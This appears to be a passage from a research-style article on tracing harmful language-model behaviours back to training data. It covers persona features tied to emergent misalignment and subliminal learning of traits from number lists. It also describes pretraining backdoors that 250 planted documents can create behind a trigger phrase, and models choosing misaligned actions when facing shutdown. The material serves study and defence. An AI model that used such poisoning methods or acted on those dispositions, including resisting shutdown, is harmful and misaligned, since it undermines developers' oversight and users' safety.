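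Training only on coding problems also produced most of these habits, although some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned the habits as part of an assistant persona during mid-training, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings that persona out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint before mid-training, which fits this explanation. If the bromide advice arose this way, the model would have learned it from earlier data, and fine-tuning would have triggered it.

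Refusal was the exception. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced it, and adding such examples to the coding problems brought it back. Goodfire's success also involved refusal. A model may learn when to refuse from specific examples, while many unrelated examples can bring out a general conversational style.

These results come from a simplified version of OLMo's fine-tuning that used LoRA and about 1% of the usual data, and at least one of them is disputed. Removing bold formatting from the training data didn't make the model use less bold, but a commenter on Rosser and Lee's post reported that it did in a quick replication that edited different data.

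Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found a similar problem with influence functions. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the most influence on whether four models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects. Rewriting the answers in these examples had much larger effects, which usually also exceeded the effects of rewriting answers in random examples.

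The same pattern appeared with refusals of harmful requests. On one safety test, a model scored 0.841 before any change. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered the score to 0.825, while deleting random ones lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the selected examples to comply lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random examples. The examples selected by influence score were effective for teaching a new behavior, but their original answers were not necessary for the old one.

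### From persona features to web documents

Researchers can use persona features to look for the earlier source. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data. A feature they called the "toxic persona" became more active in the misaligned models. Adding its direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed the misalignment.

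Vetter and colleagues found features with similar effects in their four models. Strengthening one of them in the largest model produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated these features. The top documents often involved fictional villains, domination or manipulation, while others shared only a mocking tone.

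This is a correlation, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge. The training data of the four models isn't public, so the documents came from an open collection that may resemble it. The ranking doesn't establish that any document was in the training data, let alone that it helped create the feature, since a text can activate a feature it played no part in creating.

Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. But even after the researchers cleaned up selected documents and paired them with suitable questions, the misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6%, and many answers became incoherent. When they fine-tuned on new questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4% with few incoherent answers. Synthetic examples based on random documents produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model and setting.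 The documents' content therefore contributed, but so did the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text, and the experiment can't separate those two.

### What a successful removal test proves

If removing a set of examples lowers a harmful behavior more than removing random ones, the set as a whole contributed to the behavior under those training conditions. This evidence is strong because it comes from retraining the model rather than from a formula. As with the grammar sentences that Dai and colleagues removed, it doesn't show that each example in the set contributed.

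The set may also be sufficient for the behavior without being necessary. In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, a small selection of influential examples caused substantial misalignment on its own, yet removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered the misalignment rate only slightly. The remaining examples could train the model to do much the same thing, which is the redundancy problem again. Examples may therefore have contributed to a behavior even if removing them barely changes it.

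The result is also specific to the model and training procedure. A different model might learn the same behavior from other examples. Paulo and colleagues averaged over 12 runs, so the effect on one released model could differ from that average.

The number of epochs could also affect the accuracy of attribution. More epochs could help by bringing the model closer to a minimum, or hurt by shrinking the gradients of tokens it already predicts confidently. The main attribution experiments by Paulo, Kowal, Vetter and their colleagues all used a single epoch, and none of the experiments in this section measures accuracy while varying the number of fine-tuning epochs.

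Luo and colleagues found that the effect of an intervention can change during a training run. Rewriting examples ranked as supporting a behavior often caused a large early shift that later faded, while the effect of rewriting examples at the other end of the ranking could keep growing. An investigator who tests only one checkpoint could therefore misjudge how much a set of examples matters to the final model.

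### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training examples can fail completely when they contain no visible sign of the behavior. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can still learn a behavior from such examples, which they called subliminal learning. In an example that Willison (2025) describes, a model that loves owls extends short lists of numbers, and another model trains on the results. The second model names the dolphin as its favorite animal before this training and the owl afterward.

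The effect also extends beyond harmless preferences to harmful traits. Hughes's news report on the research, *the best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, describes models that picked up violent tendencies from data that never mentioned violence. Nature Asia's summary gives the example of a GPT-4.1 model that learns from another GPT-4.1 model. It adds that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits in the study were mostly simple, so it isn't known how well more complex traits would transfer.

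This means that a harmless-looking example may still have contributed to a harmful behavior. A language model that reads the data would probably miss such an example. Gradient methods might detect it because they don't depend on visible meaning. But if thousands of number lists each contribute slightly, no single list will stand out. It may be more useful to group the examples by the model that generated them and retrain without each group, as Goodfire did with its preference data. This is possible only if the developer recorded where each example came from.

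## Tracing harmful behavior to pretraining data and reinforcement learning

Suppose the model already recommended bromide before any fine-tuning. The investigator then has to look for the source in pretraining, among billions of documents instead of a few thousand conversations. The model reads most of these documents only once, later training can overwrite what it learned from them, and many of them teach similar things.

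Retraining as a check is rarely affordable. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) needed about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chip-hours for each run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and couldn't afford to repeat the runs with other seeds. The 1,600 runs used in an earlier example to measure one worksheet's effect would take 32 million chip-hours with this model, which is fairly small.

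What the investigator can still find out depends on the behavior. Some behaviors depend on specific text, such as reciting a dangerous recipe or reacting to a phrase that someone planted in the data. Others are general dispositions that a model builds up from many sources, such as a tendency to give confident medical advice without warnings. We would expect them to leave different traces:

| Test | Behavior tied to specific text | General disposition |
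|---|---|---|
| Search of the training data | Finds matching passages | Finds shared phrases at most |
| Extraction | May reproduce the source | Has no particular source to reproduce |
| Influence scores | High for a few documents | Spread over very many |
| Retraining without the top documents | Ends the behavior if no copies remain | Changes little unless a whole category is gone |

The bromide advice may involve both a fact and a disposition. A model could learn from a few worksheets that bromide can replace chloride, while the failure to warn the user is closer to a disposition.

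### Why a few planted documents can be enough

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to create one. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more data. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

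At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Halving or doubling the amount of ordinary data for the two smallest sizes made little difference, so the number of planted documents mattered rather than their share of the data.

This seems to contradict the dilution that Wei and colleagues found in larger corpora. Ordinary text is probably diluted because it shares words and phrases with millions of other documents, and training on those keeps changing the model's predictions for it. A rare trigger appears almost nowhere else, so training on other documents does little to change what the model predicts after it. Consistent with this, the backdoor became equally strong in the 13-billion-parameter and 600-million-parameter models, even though the 250 planted documents were about a billion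 tokens apart in the larger model's training data and about 48 million apart in the smaller one's. The backdoor test was also less strict, because it accepted any gibberish, while reciting a passage requires exact wording.

Backdoors can fade with further training. Souly and colleagues taught a Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and continued training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. They didn't test whether their backdoors survive post-training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

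Corrupted text without a trigger behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. Their measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (corrupted share)^a

The values of C and a changed with model size and training time. Because the damage depends on the share of bad documents in the training data, a few hundred among billions should do very little general harm, even if the same number could create a working backdoor.

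A planted behavior is fairly easy to trace if the investigator knows the trigger and can search the training data. Documents that contain a trigger found nowhere else are very likely the source, because the model had little else to learn the association from. If the investigator doesn't know the trigger, ordinary testing may never reveal the behavior. Leave-one-out effects are also misleading here, because removing one of the 250 planted documents probably leaves enough to teach the behavior.

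Training only on the suspicious documents can be misleading too. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of it that had been instructed to answer in German. Every request for these lists mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training set, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. They suggest that the contrast with the ordinary lists let the model connect German with the name instead of with number lists in general. The experiment tested only fine-tuning, but it shows that an example's effect can depend on the rest of the training set.

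### What a text search can show

The *OLMoTrace* tool searches all 3.2 billion documents in the training data of OLMo 2 32B. It finds the longest stretches of a response that also appear in the data, keeps those with the rarest words, and ranks the documents containing them by how many keywords each document shares with the conversation. Its developers expect matching documents to be more likely than others to be influential, but warn users not to interpret a match as a cause.

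Matching text is even less informative about dispositions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. A decision is short, so it would contain few matching tokens anyway, but the matches still reveal little about why the model decided as it did.

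A failed search doesn't prove that a source is absent either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first. For passages of more than 15 tokens, the tool did much worse than a competing search method. The tool would probably also miss the chemistry worksheet if the model had paraphrased it.

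### Removing whole categories of data

Researchers can sometimes train a model without a whole category of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for text related to biological threats. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a final training stage.

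The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on one test of the targeted knowledge, with no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge. They also resisted learning it during 10,000 steps of further training on similar text. This is good evidence that the models never learned the material, rather than learning it and suppressing it. Filtering may have a larger effect in bigger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the targeted subject more as model size increased.

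Filtering works less reliably for dispositions than for precise facts. Other groups removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because models learn them from only a small part of the data, while a model can be toxic or compliant without any precise knowledge.

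Tice and colleagues tested a disposition directly. Their models answered questions about an AI system in a difficult situation, such as one facing a shutdown, by choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. One model trained on ordinary web text and another on text without most discussion of AI. Two more trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving either badly or well. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training:

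| Pretraining data | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect that extended to questions they didn't cover. The effect of the documents about misaligned AI was small and limited to the questions they covered, so the model may have learned particular answers instead of a broader disposition. The filter also removed neutral and positive discussion of AI, so we can't conclude from the second row that negative portrayals were responsible. Each condition had only one run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to the seed.

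All four models then went through the same post-training, and the researchers tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on extra documents about aligned AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But after post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Data that makes a pretrained model worse might therefore make the finished assistant better.

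### Why these experiments can't identify single documents

Tice and colleagues removed about 46 billion tokens of pretraining text, or 46 million documents if each had 1,000 tokens. Misaligned choices fell by 14 percentage points on the questions that the synthetic documents covered. If every removed document had contributed equally, each would account for about 0.0000003 points. A small fraction of the documents could also have caused the whole effect, and the experiment can't distinguish these cases. The filter targeted science-fiction characters such as HAL 9000. Grosse and colleagues' influence scores linked an assistant's answer about being shut down to a story with a similar character, a ship's computer. The filtering result makes it more plausible that such stories collectively affect a model's behavior, but it isn't evidence about that particular story.

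Removing only the highest-scoring documents may not change a disposition much. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues that used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

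Coalson and colleagues had much more success with individual tokens. They adjusted the scores to exclude both common words and isolated outliers, then trained models to avoid the 2% of tokens that seemed to contribute most to toxicity. This made toxic output 4 to 10 times less common in models with up to 1 billion parameters. Scoring whole documents can therefore miss a harmful passage among many harmless words. However, training a model to avoid tokens is a stronger change than removing them, so the reduction doesn't measure how much toxicity those tokens had caused.

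### When the model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, called rollouts. If the scoring procedure had not rewarded one bromide answer, the model would have generated different answers later. Deleting that rollout and retraining on the rest therefore doesn't show what would have happened without it.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the causal question, replay and recollection. In both, the investigator cancels the update from one rollout. Replay keeps all the later data as it was, while recollection lets the changed model generate new data from that point on.

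Suppose one rewarded bromide answer raises the share of such answers from 1% to 3%, and the model then answers 10,000 similar questions. The records will contain about 300 later bromide answers. Replay without the first answer still trains on all 300, so the first answer seems to matter very little. With recollection, there would be only about 100. Rege expresses the difference like this:

effect with recollection = average effect with replay + effect of the change in later data

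The last term can reverse the sign, as Rege proves for a problem with only two options and two rounds. Replay could therefore make a rollout look harmful when it helped.

Better records don't solve this in general, because they don't show how the source of the data would have responded to a different model. They can be enough if the model affects later data only through its own answers, as it might when it trains on a fixed list of math problems with an automatic checker. The investigator can then give each recorded sequence of later answers a weight:

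weight = probability of the sequence under the changed model / probability under the original model

This requires that the original model could have produced every sequence the changed model might produce. It also requires an average over many possible sequences, while a developer usually has the records of just one run. When the learning rate is small, replay is a good approximation of recollection under certain conditions, because the difference between them shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

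### Estimating the effect of a rollout

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define a leave-one-out effect that uses recollection and estimate it without retraining. Their formula starts with the small parameter change from removing one use of a training sample, then follows it through each later step:

change after the step = (I − (r/b) × H) × change before the step + S × change at the start of the round

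Here r is the learning rate, b is the batch size, H is the curvature of the loss summed over the batch, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the change as it is. The first part describes how later updates amplify or reduce the change. The part with S accounts for the different data the changed model would generate.

They tested the method by retraining two simulated robots with parts of the data removed, letting the changed models generate new data. The linear datamodeling scores were:

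| Method | Ant robot | HalfCheetah robot |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the part for new data | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn, but scores near 0.2 are still low. Leaving out the part of RL-IF that handles new data made almost no difference. However, the test covered only two rounds of training, which gave the feedback Rege describes little time to build up, so the result doesn't show that this feedback is unimportant. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could be larger in other settings.

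They then used the simpler version to remove harmful samples and trained again on the rest. Across six control tasks, this reduced the number of rollouts needed to reach a given performance by 43% on average. When they used it in training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text, toxicity fell more than three times as fast on average. These results are useful for choosing training data, but the experiments didn't test whether the method can find the rollouts behind a particular behavior.

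### A test with a known cause

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) runs that kind of test with a set of tools called BehaviorTrace. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned a harmless planted behavior, responding to one made-up word with another, from ten supervised examples. It then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus for containing the made-up response. The rollouts that earned it are the known cause.

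In an earlier, similar experiment, Nautiyal removed the rollouts that had earned the bonus and retrained the model. The rate of the behavior fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. A good attribution method should therefore be able to find the cause.

Several methods seemed to work at first. Between 38% and 42% of the rollouts they ranked highest had earned the bonus, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking rollouts only by gradient size, which uses no information about the behavior, gave almost the same results. It matched or beat the best method for two of the three seeds.

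The training algorithm explains why. It generates several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers all receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. If one receives a bonus of 8 and the others receive 0, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58, so the model updates. Bonuses therefore created larger gradients, and a tracing method could find the steps that updated the model without finding the rollouts that taught the behavior. Among the early steps that updated the model, every method performed at about chance, partly because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient.

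Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each answer, but no gradient method identified the behavior better than the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. At the checkpoints tested, 82% to 93% of answers already contained the made-up response, so answers without it were unusual. After a correction for log-probability, the main gradient method had AUCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 with the three seeds. On a new set of answers from the second model, its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, so an investigator who tested only one set could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

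Individual tokens again gave clearer results. With all three seeds, the gradient of the made-up response alone pointed in a direction similar to the behavior's. The experiment covers only one small model and one artificial behavior. Nautiyal also had to generate new answers for the detailed tests because the training logs didn't contain the original text. Developers who want to trace behavior later should save the full text of rollouts along with their rewards.

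The investigator should also consider whether the reward caused the behavior, as it did with OpenAI's goblins. Retraining with a corrected reward would test this directly, without the need to estimate how much each of thousands of rollouts contributed.

### What an investigator can claim

Matlin and colleagues argue that each type of attribution claim needs its own evidence. For example, a ranking of influential documents doesn't show that changing the data would improve a model, and even if a change works, the explanation behind it may be wrong. The table below applies this approach to the situations an investigator is likely to face. It assumes suitable controls, such as comparable non-members for a membership test and random removals for a retraining test.

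| Training phase | Exposures | What the investigator has | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | One | Finished model only | Usually none about a single document |
| Pretraining | Hundreds of copies | Finished model and similar text from outside the data | The model memorized the passage, so some version of it was in the data |
| Pretraining | Any number | Searchable training data | The text was in the data |
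| Pretraining | A few hundred planted documents | Searchable training data and the trigger | The documents with the trigger were in the data and are the likely cause |
| Pretraining | Any number | Finished model and training data, but no retraining | Influence scores identify candidates for further tests |
| Pretraining | One each for many similar documents | Enough compute to train with and without the category | The category affects the behavior in models trained this way |
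| Mid-training | One each for a collection | A close reference model, or an earlier checkpoint and more documents | The collection was in the data, but usually not which documents |
| Fine-tuning | One or more passes | The original pretrained model as a reference | A particular example was probably in the data, especially after full fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning | One or more passes | Training data, starting checkpoint and repeated retraining | A group of examples contributed to the behavior |
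| Fine-tuning | One or more passes | An exactly repeatable run with smooth training | An estimate of one example's effect on this particular model |
| Reinforcement learning | One or a few updates per rollout | Saved rollouts and checkpoints | Some rollouts or training steps are candidates for further tests |
| Reinforcement learning | One or a few updates per rollout | Repeated runs that generate new rollouts, with several seeds | A group of rollouts or a reward rule contributed to the behavior |
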